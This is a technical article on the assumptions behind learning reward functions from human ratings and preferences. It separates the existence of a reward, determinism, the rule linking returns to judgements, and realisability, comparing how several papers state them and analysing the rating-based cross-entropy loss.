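# Assuming a deterministic, realisable reward function when learning from human ratings and preferences

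## Learning a reward function from ratings and comparisons

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers, from people's judgements, a numerical measure of how good a piece of behaviour is. It is part of reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, guided by numbers called rewards that score its steps. An engineer usually writes the rule that produces the rewards, but for many tasks nobody knows what to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic. It also describes problems caused by a slightly wrong rule, such as a system that quits a game early to avoid negative rewards. People can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot state a rule for it, so the engineer collects their judgements and uses them to infer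 one. Developers of large language models made this approach famous as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The same methods are also used to teach simulated robots to walk.

### Trajectories and returns

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state $s$ (for a robot, say, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action $a$. A transition function then gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$ is the resulting sequence of states and actions. People often judge a short clip from a longer trajectory, and the same definitions apply to clips.

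A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For example, a robot fetching a cup in three steps might earn 1 for reaching the table, 0 for pausing, and 2 for grasping the cup. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 2 = 2.62$. A clumsier attempt that earns 0, 1 and 1 has a return of $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$.

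A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may be random. One policy can produce many different trajectories. Its expected return is the average of $G(\tau)$ over those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a policy that produces the better attempt three times in four and the clumsier one otherwise has an expected return of about 2.39. Training means searching for a policy with the highest possible expected return.

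In reward learning, the reward function $r$ is not given. The standard assumption is that the person judging has a true but unobserved reward function, $r^*$, which gives each trajectory a true return, $G^*(\tau)$. The learner can find out about $r^*$ only through that person's judgements.

### Ratings and comparisons

A rating is a judgement of one trajectory on a fixed scale. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed people one clip at a time and asked for a whole number from 0 to $n-1$, where the designer can choose any number of classes $n$ from two up. With three classes, the labels might be "bad", "neutral" and "good". Each class corresponds to a range of returns, with "bad" below one threshold and "good" above a higher one, but the person never states the thresholds. The effect of adding classes varied in White and colleagues' simulations, helping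 a two-legged walker and hurting a four-legged one.

A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and each answer carries one bit of purely relative information. Someone who watches two terrible attempts can say which is less terrible, or in some versions that they are equally good, but cannot say that both are bad. Ratings can express this, and participants in the study by White and colleagues also found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing. But ratings, unlike comparisons, require "good" to keep the same meaning from the first clip to the last. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite research in which people's internal standards shift over time, so they let their rating classes split and merge during training.

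### Fitting a reward model

The learner approximates $r^*$ with a reward model $\hat r_\theta$, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, that takes a state and an action and returns a number. Summing these numbers along a trajectory, with the same discounting, gives a predicted return $\hat G_\theta(\tau)$. The learner fits the model by adjusting $\theta$ until the predicted returns agree with the human judgements. Because people judge whole trajectories but the model assigns a reward to every step, the learner always has to infer how much each step contributed.

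Researchers measure a reward function's agreement with ratings in different ways. White and colleagues treat the task as classification and predict which class the person will pick. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) adds a version that predicts the rating as a number. Kharyal and colleagues take one trajectory from each class and check whether the predicted returns put them in the right order.

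With comparisons the learner needs a formula that turns two returns into the probability of an answer. A link function, $\sigma$, does this job. It takes the difference between two returns and gives the probability that the person prefers one trajectory to the other:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(G^*(\tau_1) - G^*(\tau_2)\big)$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the most common choice, the link function is the logistic curve, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The two attempts at fetching the cup differ in return by $2.62 - 1.71 = 0.91$, and $1/(1+e^{-0.91})$ is about 0.71, so the model predicts that the person picks the better attempt 71% of the time. That probability would be 50% if the returns were equal and more than 99% if they differed by 5. A judge who never made mistakes would pick the better attempt every time, however small the difference.

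To fit the reward model, the learner uses its own predicted returns in this formula to compute the probability of each answer the person gave. If it predicts returns of 2.62 for the better attempt and 1.71 for the other, an answer in favour of the better attempt has probability 0.71, and an answer against it has probability 0.29. The learner multiplies the probabilities of all the answers and adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the product, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

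The fitted model then takes the place of the missing reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the predicted return. Some projects collect all their judgements first. Others ask about some trajectories, update the reward model, train the policy, and then ask about the new trajectories it produces. Kaufmann and colleagues note that in both arrangements the model is fitted to tell trajectories apart but then used to steer a policy, and a model that distinguishes trajectories well may still lead to a poor policy.

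### Where random choice models came from

The idea that a fixed value lies behind inconsistent answers is much older than reinforcement learning. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone (1927) noted that a person comparing the same two objects on different occasions gives different answers. His examples included lifted weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. He assumed that each handwriting sample has a fixed position on a scale of excellence, but that the observer's impression of it fluctuates around that position. The observer picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. The share of occasions on which the observer picks sample A over sample B then gives the distance between them on the scale, relative to the size of the fluctuations.

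Thurstone used the normal distribution for the fluctuations. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked out the same model in the 1920s to rank chess players. In 1959, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce worked directly with choice probabilities, without describing inner impressions. He required the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are on offer. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) explains that, for choices between pairs, Luce's condition is equivalent to a version of Thurstone's theory in which the difference between two fluctuations follows a logistic distribution. The predictions of this version are almost indistinguishable from those of the version with normal fluctuations.

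The main reason to hold the value fixed when choices vary is that it is the quantity being measured, and without it the answers can't be combined into a measurement. Thurstone showed this by counting equations and unknowns. Five handwriting samples form ten pairs, and the observed proportion for each pair gives one equation. After setting a zero point and a unit, and assuming that fluctuations correlate to the same degree in every pair, he had nine unknowns, which ten equations are enough to solve for. If he had let the correlation differ from pair to pair, every new equation would have added a new unknown, and the problem would have had no solution.

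The randomness in these models can be interpreted in different ways. Thurstone and Luce placed it in the act of choosing. The economist Daniel McFadden attributed it to the analyst's ignorance, as the Nobel Prize committee's background paper (2000) on his work explains. In his model, each person always takes the option with the highest utility. That utility is the sum of a part that depends on what the analyst has recorded and a part that reflects the person's own tastes, which the analyst cannot see and therefore treats as random. If the unseen part follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula for two options is again the logistic one. The same 71% can therefore describe either one person whose choices vary or a group of people who each choose consistently but differ in ways that nobody recorded.

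### Whether the true function is within reach

No reward model can represent every function. The set of functions a model can represent is its hypothesis class, and realisability is the assumption that the true function, here $r^*$, belongs to that class. This assumption fails if, for example, a model computes reward by multiplying a robot's speed by one adjustable number, but the person likes a brisk walking pace and dislikes anything slower or faster. The model can assign more reward to higher speeds or to lower speeds, but no value of that number gives the most reward to a speed in the middle.

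Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that asks how much data a learner needs, has two settings that differ on this assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, explain them with papayas. A learner wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty, and its hypothesis class consists of rectangles on a chart of those two features: inside the rectangle tasty, outside not. In the realisable case some rectangle gets every papaya right. That buys a strong promise. For a class with a finite number of functions, $|H|$, and independent random examples, it is enough to have

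$$m \ge \frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any function in the class that fits them all has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on new cases. With a million functions, an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, 369 examples suffice.

The agnostic case drops the assumption and guarantees only that the learner's error will be at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best function in the class. If the best rectangle gets 20% of papayas wrong, a learner with the same $\varepsilon$ of 5% is guaranteed an error of at most 25%, and more papayas cannot bring it below 20%. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) describes the realisable setting as the original one and credits the agnostic setting to Haussler and to Kearns, Schapire and Sellie. For yes-or-no predictions the difference is limited, since the same classes are learnable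 in both settings. For functions that output real numbers, according to *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025), agnostic learning is strictly more demanding. Reward functions output real numbers, but the theorem does not carry over directly, because it concerns learners that see those numbers, and a person who rates clips never reveals them. It is still a reason not to treat realisability as a formality.

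The learner can fail on the papayas in two ways. The boundary between tasty and not tasty may have a shape that no rectangle matches, in which case a richer class of shapes would help. Or two papayas of exactly the same colour and softness may taste different. Then no function of colour and softness can label both correctly, however large the class. The textbook's realisability assumption rules out both problems. Work on reward learning often splits it into an assumption that the reward is deterministic, meaning that the recorded state and action determine it, and an assumption that $r^*$ lies in the hypothesis class.

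### Three places where chance can enter

A reward function can be deterministic even when the environment's transitions are random. For example, a robot on a wet floor might take the same step twice and slip only once. This randomness affects which trajectory occurs, but the recorded trajectory includes any slip, so it still has exactly one return. The expected return averages over this randomness.

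It can also enter through the reward. Suppose the robot brings coffee that is sometimes cold, and its log contains joint positions but no temperatures. Two runs can then have identical logs but deserve different rewards, like the two papayas with the same recorded features. The logged trajectory therefore has a range of possible returns around an average. Notation often obscures this. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues define the reward function as giving a single number for each state and action, but shortly afterwards write the reward as if it were a random draw.

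Finally, the person's judgement can vary at random. The coffee and its true return are the same, but the person calls the clip good on Monday and neutral on Tuesday. Thurstone described this variation, and it is the usual reason for including a link function in the model. Simulated experiments often leave this variation out. White and colleagues simulated a teacher that always answered according to the true return, so those runs cannot show how well a method handles inconsistent judgements. They had to use real people to test that.

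When the same log has two different ratings, the table of ratings doesn't show whether the coffee differed in some unrecorded way or the person changed their mind. Showing a person the same recording twice helps to tell these apart, because the coffee cannot have changed between viewings. Kharyal and colleagues allow random transitions in their formal setting, but for their proofs they assume a deterministic reward and ratings without error.

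## How to write the assumption down

Kharyal and colleagues make two numbered assumptions, one about the person and one about the hypothesis class. Assumption 1 is that the person has an unknown deterministic reward function $r^*$, which gives every trajectory in the dataset a return. The person sorts the trajectories into rating classes "in a noise-free manner", with each class covering a range of returns. Assumption 2 is that $r^*$ belongs to the hypothesis class.

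Assumption 1 is compact, but it makes three claims at once. Someone who accepts that a reward function exists but doubts that people rate without error has to reject the whole assumption, even though some of the reasoning built on it might still hold. Writing four separate claims is safer because an author can then keep, weaken or drop each one without changing the others.

### The four claims

Everything else depends on existence. One reward function lies behind every judgement in the dataset $\mathcal D$, and it stays the same from the first judgement to the last:

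$$\exists\, r^*:\mathcal S\times\mathcal A\to\mathbb R \quad \text{shared by all judgements in } \mathcal D$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states and $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions. The claim can fail if a project pools answers from two people, one of whom wants the cup quickly while the other wants nothing spilled. Even if each person has a reward function, the pooled dataset may not have one. Kharyal and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of eight participants by training separate reward models for each person. Pooling would have been awkward anyway, because participants chose their own number of rating classes, ranging from 4 to 12.

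The next claim is that the reward is deterministic. If $R_t$ is the reward that actually occurs at step $t$, then

$$R_t = r^*(s_t,a_t) \quad\text{for every } t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G^*(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\, r^*(s_t,a_t)$$

is one number for each trajectory. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks a designer can express as a reward function. They assume deterministic rewards throughout, and remark in a proof that the return is therefore "not a random variable". Their algorithm depends on this. It turns each statement of the form "this trajectory is better than that one" into an inequality between two returns, then searches for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities. If returns were random, the same inequality could be true on one run and false on the next.

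A judgement rule then connects returns to what the person says. For noise-free ratings there are fixed thresholds $b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_n$, and

$$c(\tau)=k \iff b_k \le G^*(\tau) < b_{k+1}$$

where $c(\tau)$ is the rating. For noise-free comparisons, the person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ whenever $G^*(\tau_1) > G^*(\tau_2)$, and the author has to add what happens in a tie. If the person can make mistakes, the rule is instead that they prefer $\tau_1$ with probability $\sigma(G^*(\tau_1)-G^*(\tau_2))$.

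"Noisy judgements" is not a sufficient description. The rule has to name the link function, and it should say whether the learner knows it.

The last claim is realisability, $r^*\in\mathcal H$, where $\mathcal H$ is the hypothesis class. Papers use the letter $\mathcal R$ for different sets, so the notation is worth checking. Kharyal and colleagues use it for the feasible set, the functions in the class that agree with the data, so in their paper $r^*\in\mathcal R$ follows from the assumptions. Most of the other papers below use it for the whole hypothesis class, which makes $r^*\in\mathcal R$ the realisability assumption itself.

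The other three claims are meaningless unless $r^*$ exists. If it does, any combination of the three can still fail. For example, the log may not record why the coffee was cold, the person may change their mind between Monday and Tuesday, and the model may be unable to represent a preference for a medium walking speed.

It isn't always obvious which claim, if any, has failed. Kharyal and colleagues found that participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns under the simulator's own reward. They interpret this as a sign that people have preferences the simulator's reward doesn't capture. If so, all four claims may still hold, with an $r^*$ that differs from the simulator's reward. But inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern, and would make the noise-free rule false. We can't tell from the returns alone which explanation is right.

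### Rewards per step and rewards per trajectory

So far $r^*$ has been a function of one state and one action. Some papers instead assume that the person assigns a single number to the whole trajectory, with no requirement that it break down into steps:

$$G^*:(\mathcal S\times\mathcal A)^T\to\mathbb R$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. Every reward per step yields a reward per trajectory, by adding up, but the reverse fails. Abel and colleagues prove this with two states and two actions. A delivery robot gives a concrete version of their example. The robot passes two corners and can sound its horn or stay quiet at each. The person wants exactly one hoot, and doesn't care where.

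Let the rewards for hooting and staying quiet be $h_1$ and $q_1$ at the first corner, and $h_2$ and $q_2$ at the second. The two good trajectories have returns $h_1+\gamma q_2$ and $q_1+\gamma h_2$. The two bad ones, with two hoots or none, have returns $h_1+\gamma h_2$ and $q_1+\gamma q_2$. The returns in each pair add up to the same total, $h_1+q_1+\gamma(h_2+q_2)$. If each good trajectory had a higher return than each bad one, the good pair would have the higher total, so no choice of the four rewards works. A reward per trajectory can avoid this problem by giving 1 to the good trajectories and 0 to the bad ones.

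The person in this example is consistent, makes no errors and has a definite value for every trajectory. The assumption "the human has a reward function over states and actions" still excludes this person. One remedy is to record more in the state. If the state includes whether the robot has already hooted, the per-step reward at the second corner can depend on that.

Language models take this remedy to its limit because their state is normally the prompt plus all the text so far, so a reward given at the final word can depend on the entire response. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole response as a single action for this reason. The choice between the two kinds of reward is therefore mostly a matter of notation for language models that produce one response to one prompt. It matters more for a robot whose state is a list of joint angles, because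 rewarding each step separately then restricts what the person is assumed to want.

The choice also affects which training algorithms can be used. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, allow both kinds of reward. They point out that a reward per trajectory requires a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from one number at the end of each trajectory. To use standard algorithms, which expect a reward at every step, they have the person compare single state-action pairs instead. This also changes the judgement rule, because the person must now say which of two moves is better without seeing where either leads.

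### Random answers from a fixed reward

Wang and colleagues nearly separate the four claims. They assume an underlying reward function, and state separately the assumption that it belongs to a known class. Their stand-in for the human, a "comparison oracle", receives two trajectories and returns a random answer that favours $\tau_1$ with probability $\sigma(r^*(\tau_1)-r^*(\tau_2))$. The reward itself is fixed. Their definitions contain an apparent slip that anyone copying them should correct. They write the per-step reward as a function of a whole trajectory, but the formula that follows applies it to a single state and action.

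They also assume that the learner knows the link function, that $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, and that the function's slope stays above some positive number $\alpha$ over the whole range of possible differences in return. The slope condition excludes error-free answers, because an error-free person corresponds to a link function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and is flat everywhere else. The theorem therefore doesn't cover noise-free judgement, even though that might seem like the easiest case of a noisy model.

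Song and colleagues also exclude deterministic preferences, but they do so by bounding the reward. They compare methods for training language models on preferences, and assume that a person picks between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward whose absolute value is at most $R$. They note that deterministic preferences would require an unbounded reward. The logistic curve approaches 1 but never reaches it, so only an infinite difference in reward would make an answer certain.

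In a Bradley–Terry model, the bound on the reward is therefore also part of the noise assumption, because it limits how reliable the person can be. With $R=1$, the rewards of two responses can differ by at most 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the person picks the worse response at least about 12% of the time, even when comparing the best possible response with the worst. Several papers assume rewards between 0 and 1, which allows a difference of at most 1 and a probability of at most 0.73. If annotators agree on some pair 95% of the time, that assumption is false for them, however good the reward model is. The author can fix this by allowing a larger range of rewards, or by multiplying the difference by a constant inside $\sigma$.

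Kharyal and colleagues call their Assumption 1 common in theoretical work on learning from preferences, and cite Song and colleagues as the example. Both papers assume that one reward function lies behind the judgements and returns a single number for a given input, although Kharyal and colleagues attach that number to a step and Song and colleagues to a whole response. Only Kharyal and colleagues also assume noise-free labels. Song and colleagues draw every label at random, and they criticise earlier counterexamples for assuming deterministic preferences. The citation therefore supports the deterministic-reward part of the assumption, but it is not evidence that theorists commonly assume error-free judgements.

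Song and colleagues are less explicit, introducing a class of reward functions without stating that $r^*$ belongs to it. Yet they use a lemma from earlier work that bounds the average squared error in predicted reward differences by a quantity proportional to $\log|\mathcal R|/N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. This bound shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, so it can hold only if the class contains a function that matches the true differences on the kind of pairs in the data. The lemma therefore needs some form of realisability, though its statement doesn't mention it.

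Their main results directly assume the outcome of training, which is that the learned reward is close to $r^*$ on average over responses from the model before preference training. This is a reasonable alternative when nobody knows what a large network can represent, but the reader has to believe instead that training succeeded.

The hypothesis class may also be implicit in the method. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Song and colleagues write out the reward functions it can nonetheless express:

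$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, $\beta$ is a constant, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Each policy the network can represent gives one reward function. Realisability for DPO is therefore a claim about policies, and an author who writes only "$r^*\in\mathcal H$" should say that $\mathcal H$ is the set of these reward functions.

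### Wordings that merge or replace claims

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the methods used for language models, calls $r^*$ the "oracular reward" and assumes it is deterministic. The survey acknowledges that this reward may be impossible to learn or even to access, and that some researchers dispute its existence. It also says that a deterministic reward implies that a person gives the same response the same score every time.

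That conclusion needs another premise, which their setup supplies by defining a rating as the reward itself, $r=R^*(c,o)$ for a prompt $c$ and an output $o$. This makes ratings noise-free by definition, whereas a Thurstone-style judge gives different scores on different days even though the reward is fixed. For comparisons the same survey uses the Bradley–Terry model, so it assumes that people often make errors when comparing outputs but never when rating them. Chaudhari and colleagues have good reasons to object to a single score per response, because people differ from one another and one person's preferences vary with things nobody recorded. Differences between people call into question whether a single reward function exists. Variation within one person may come from a random reward or from a noisy judge, and their proposed remedy, a distribution over scores for each response, does not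 distinguish between the two.

It is also possible to drop the reward function altogether. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, start from the probability $P^*(x,a^1,a^2)$ that a person prefers response $a^1$ to response $a^2$ for prompt $x$. The learner has a finite class $\mathcal P$ of candidate functions for this probability, and realisability becomes

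$$P^*\in\mathcal P$$

The only structural requirement is that the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1. Answers generated from a reward function through the Bradley–Terry model are a special case, in which the reward determines $P^*$. The general version also covers people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can reproduce under that model. It still assumes that a fixed $P^*$ exists and that the model class $\mathcal P$ contains it, so existence and realisability are now assumed for the preference probability instead of the reward. Switching to the general version therefore doesn't help someone who worries that the model class is too small, unless $\mathcal P$ is large enough.

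### When an average reward is enough

Conditional-mean realisability is a weaker form of the assumption, familiar from work on contextual bandits. A contextual bandit is a decision problem with one step: the system sees a context $x$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $R$. Answering a prompt fits this description. The reward may differ between two occurrences of the same context and action, but it has an average, and the hypothesis class must contain that average:

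$$\bar r(x,a)=\mathbb E[R\mid x,a], \qquad \bar r\in\mathcal H$$

A 2026 paper by the same four researchers as the work on preference probabilities contains something close to this. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, mainly study Bradley–Terry choices with a reward that belongs to a finite class. In an appendix they let the learner see a numerical score for each response, equal to the true reward plus noise:

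$$\tilde r_t=r^*(x_t,a_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

The learner picks the function in the class with the smallest total squared error on these scores, and the realisability assumption is unchanged. If the noise averages zero for every context and action, $r^*$ is the average score and this is conditional-mean realisability. The appendix describes $\varepsilon_t$ as random noise without giving its average, so anyone borrowing the wording should add the condition $\mathbb E[\varepsilon_t\mid x_t,a_t]=0$. The condition fails if, for example, raters give every long answer 0.2 points too many. The average score for long answers is then $r^*+0.2$, and more data will not correct the error.

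Squared error is what makes the average sufficient. For any candidate function $f$,

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x,a)-R)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(f(x,a)-\bar r(x,a))^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x,a)\big]$$

The last term is the scatter of the rewards around their average, and it doesn't depend on $f$. Minimising the left side therefore means getting $f$ as close as possible to $\bar r$. Suppose coffee is worth 1 when hot and 0 when cold, and it is hot four times in five. Predicting 0.8 gives an average squared error of 0.16, while predicting 1 gives 0.2. The learner therefore learns to predict 0.8, even though it never saw that score. The result is the same whether the coffee or the rater varied, as long as the scores have the right average.

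With several steps there is a further condition. The average reward for a recorded state and action must be the same however the system got there. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a setting where this can fail. The reward is a fixed number for each true state, but the system sees only noisy observations and never the state itself. Given the history of observations and actions, it can work out a probability $b(s)$ for each possible state $s$, and the best available description of the reward is an average:

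$$r_b(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$$

Two histories can end in the same observation and still imply different expected rewards. A robot that came straight from the coffee machine might have a 95% chance of carrying a hot cup, and one that waited in the corridor a 30% chance, so their expected rewards are 0.95 and 0.30. Because their last log entries are identical, a model needs some of the earlier history to return both values. "The average reward given what is recorded" is therefore incomplete until the author says which part of the record the model receives. Zolnouri and Cayci also have an assumption headed "realizability", but it concerns how states change and produce observations, so the heading alone doesn't show that a paper has assumed anything about the reward.

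The average stops being enough when the person sees the actual outcome and gives a comparison or a class instead of a number. Take an attempt A that earns 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so its average return is 2, and an attempt B that always earns 1. Judged by the averages, a Bradley–Terry person should prefer A with probability $\sigma(2-1)$, about 73%. But this person reacts to the return that occurred, so the true probability is

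$$0.2\,\sigma(10-1)+0.8\,\sigma(0-1)\approx 0.42$$

Most answers favour B, so a reward model fitted to them ranks B above A, even if the model class contains the exact average reward. Ratings have the same problem. If "good" starts at a return of 1, a person who makes no errors always calls B good and calls A bad four times in five.

Conditional-mean realisability can replace the deterministic claim when people give numerical scores with the right average, the learner minimises squared error, and the goal is a high expected return. It can also work with comparisons or rating classes if the person sees only the recording and judges it by what it is worth on average. The author can then define the return $G^*$ as this average, so each recording has exactly one return.

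### A model wording

The published versions differ in every column of this table, including the last.

| Work | Reward function | What it scores | Judgements | Realisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharyal and colleagues | Fixed, deterministic | Each step | Ratings without error | $r^*$ in the class |
| Wang and colleagues | Fixed | Each step or a whole trajectory | Random comparisons, known link function | $r^*$ in the class |
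| Song and colleagues | Fixed, bounded | A whole response | Bradley–Terry comparisons | Not stated in the setup |
| Abel and colleagues | Deterministic | Each step | A designer supplies the ordering | Tested, not assumed |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Fixed, deterministic | A whole response | Ratings equal to the reward; Bradley–Terry comparisons | A model can approximate the reward |
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | None needed | Pairs of responses | Random comparisons with probability $P^*$ | $P^*$ in the class |
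| Wu and colleagues (2026) | Fixed, between 0 and 1 | A whole response | Bradley–Terry comparisons, or scores plus noise | $r^*$ in the class |
| Zolnouri and Cayci | Fixed on hidden states | Each step | Bradley–Terry comparisons | Stated for the dynamics |

For comparisons from one person, with a reward per step, an author could write the following.

Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of reward functions that the model can represent, and let $\mathcal D$ be the judgements of one person.

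1. *Existence.* One function $r^*:\mathcal S\times\mathcal A\to[0,B]$ underlies every judgement in $\mathcal D$.
2. *Deterministic reward.* The reward at step $t$ equals $r^*(s_t,a_t)$, so each trajectory has exactly one return, $G^*(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t r^*(s_t,a_t)$.
3. *Judgements.* Given the trajectories, the person's answers are independent of one another. The person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability $\sigma(G^*(\tau_1)-G^*(\tau_2))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.
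4. *Realisability.* $r^*\in\mathcal H$.

Item 3 includes independence because maximum likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the answers, which is only correct if one answer doesn't influence the next. The upper limit $B$ has to be large enough to allow the annotators' actual rates of agreement.

Changing one claim then means changing one item, or occasionally two. For ratings without error, item 3 becomes: "There are fixed thresholds $b_0<\dots<b_n$, and the person gives $\tau$ the rating $k$ exactly when $b_k\le G^*(\tau)<b_{k+1}$." For a random reward with a numerical score at each step, item 2 becomes: "The reward at step $t$ has average $r^*(s_t,a_t)$, whatever happened earlier." Item 3 becomes: "Each score equals the reward plus noise that averages zero." Item 4 stays the same, since $r^*$ now stands for the average. An author who does not assume a reward function keeps only the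 assumptions that $P^*$ is fixed, that answers are independent and that $P^*\in\mathcal P$.

Conditions on the algorithm belong in a separate list from assumptions about $r^*$. Kharyal and colleagues' third assumption is that the sorting routine in their training loss returns exact ranks. They tested it by running the routine and found that it held for a wide range of settings. They also proved a version of their result that tolerates small errors. Nobody can test assumptions about $r^*$ this way, so readers should be able to see exactly how much of a proof depends on them.

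## What the assumption guarantees when learning from ratings

If all four claims hold and the ratings contain no errors, $r^*$ belongs to the feasible set. No learner can narrow the set further from the ratings alone, because every function in it fits them equally well. Whether a method finds the set depends on its loss, the number that training minimises. With the loss that White and colleagues use, a method can miss the set. Kharyal and colleagues designed a replacement, R4, that provably finds it if the ranking routine meets certain conditions.

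### The cross-entropy loss

White and colleagues first rescale the predicted returns so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde G(\tau)=\frac{\hat G_\theta(\tau)-\min_{\tau'}\hat G_\theta(\tau')}{\max_{\tau'}\hat G_\theta(\tau')-\min_{\tau'}\hat G_\theta(\tau')}$$

They then divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one range per class, with boundaries $0=B_0\le B_1\le\dots\le B_n=1$. The learner sets the boundaries using the number of clips in each class. Suppose six clips have rescaled returns of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the person called two clips bad, three neutral and one good. The learner puts $B_1$ halfway between the second and third returns, at 0.2, and $B_2$ halfway between the fifth and sixth, at 0.9. It would choose the same boundaries whichever two clips the person had called bad.

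The modelled probability that the person gives rating $i$ is

$$Q_i(\tau)=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde G(\tau)-B_i)(\tilde G(\tau)-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-k(\tilde G(\tau)-B_j)(\tilde G(\tau)-B_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when the return lies between the two boundaries, so the class whose range contains the return gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ describes how reliable the person is. Error-free rating is the limit in which $k$ grows without bound. The loss is the cross-entropy,

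$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{\tau}\log Q_{c(\tau)}(\tau)$$

where $c(\tau)$ is the rating the person gave. Minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood of the ratings.

This loss accounts for the order of the classes, because every class probability depends on the position of one return on a line. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* criticises it for ignoring that order, so that mistaking a 3 for a 4 would be no better than mistaking it for a 1. The criticism is fair of cross-entropy in general, but not of this version. With five classes of equal width and $k=30$, the value used in that paper, a clip with the top rating adds 1.7 to the loss if its return is in the middle of the next class down, 5.3 if it is two classes down and 11.3 if it is three down.

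### Where the loss pulls returns

Both White and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues say that the probability of a class is highest when the return is at the midpoint of its range. The numerator does peak there, but the denominator also changes with the return. Expanding the exponent, without the factor $k$, gives

$$-(\tilde G-B_i)(\tilde G-B_{i+1})=-\tilde G^2+(B_i+B_{i+1})\,\tilde G-B_iB_{i+1}$$

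The term $-\tilde G^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels. With two classes split at 0.5, what remains is

$$Q_{\text{good}}=\sigma\big(k(\tilde G-0.5)\big)$$

This is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model, with the boundary replacing the second trajectory. Because the curve never decreases, the best return for a good clip is 1, rather than the midpoint of 0.75, and the best return for a bad clip is 0.

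For more classes, let $m_i$ be the midpoint of class $i$. The slope of the log-probability is

$$\frac{d\log Q_i}{d\tilde G}=2k\Big(m_i-\sum_j Q_j\,m_j\Big)$$

The sum is a weighted average of all the midpoints. The top class has a higher midpoint than any such average, so its slope is always positive and the loss pulls its clips to 1. Similarly, the bottom class's slope is always negative, and the loss pulls its clips to 0. For a class in between, the slope can reach zero, and with classes of equal width and $k=30$ it does so at or very near the midpoint. White and colleagues illustrate their claim with five equal classes and $k=30$, where the top class has a probability of 76% at its midpoint, 0.9, but 92% at 1.

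Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a probability function, which they call novel, that replaces the product with the squared distance to the midpoint. The squared return cancels here too, and the new formula is identical to the old one when the classes have equal width. Widths often differ because the boundaries come from the data, and the new formula then makes two neighbouring classes equally likely halfway between their midpoints instead of at their shared boundary. With boundaries at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, a return of 0.45 lies in the top range, but the new formula makes the middle class more likely.

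Rose and colleagues also tested values of $k$ from 0.1 to 10 on simulated ratings and recommend a value near 1. With the original formula, $k=1$ gave the best average in four of six settings, though some margins were tiny. For a four-legged robot with six classes, it averaged 478 against 474, with a spread of about 138 on both. With two classes split at 0.5 and $k=1$, the modelled probability of "good" never exceeds 62%, and the pull towards the ends stays strong at every return. At $k=30$, the probability is above 99.9% at a return of 0.75, so the pull there is almost gone.

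### What this changes in the case against the loss

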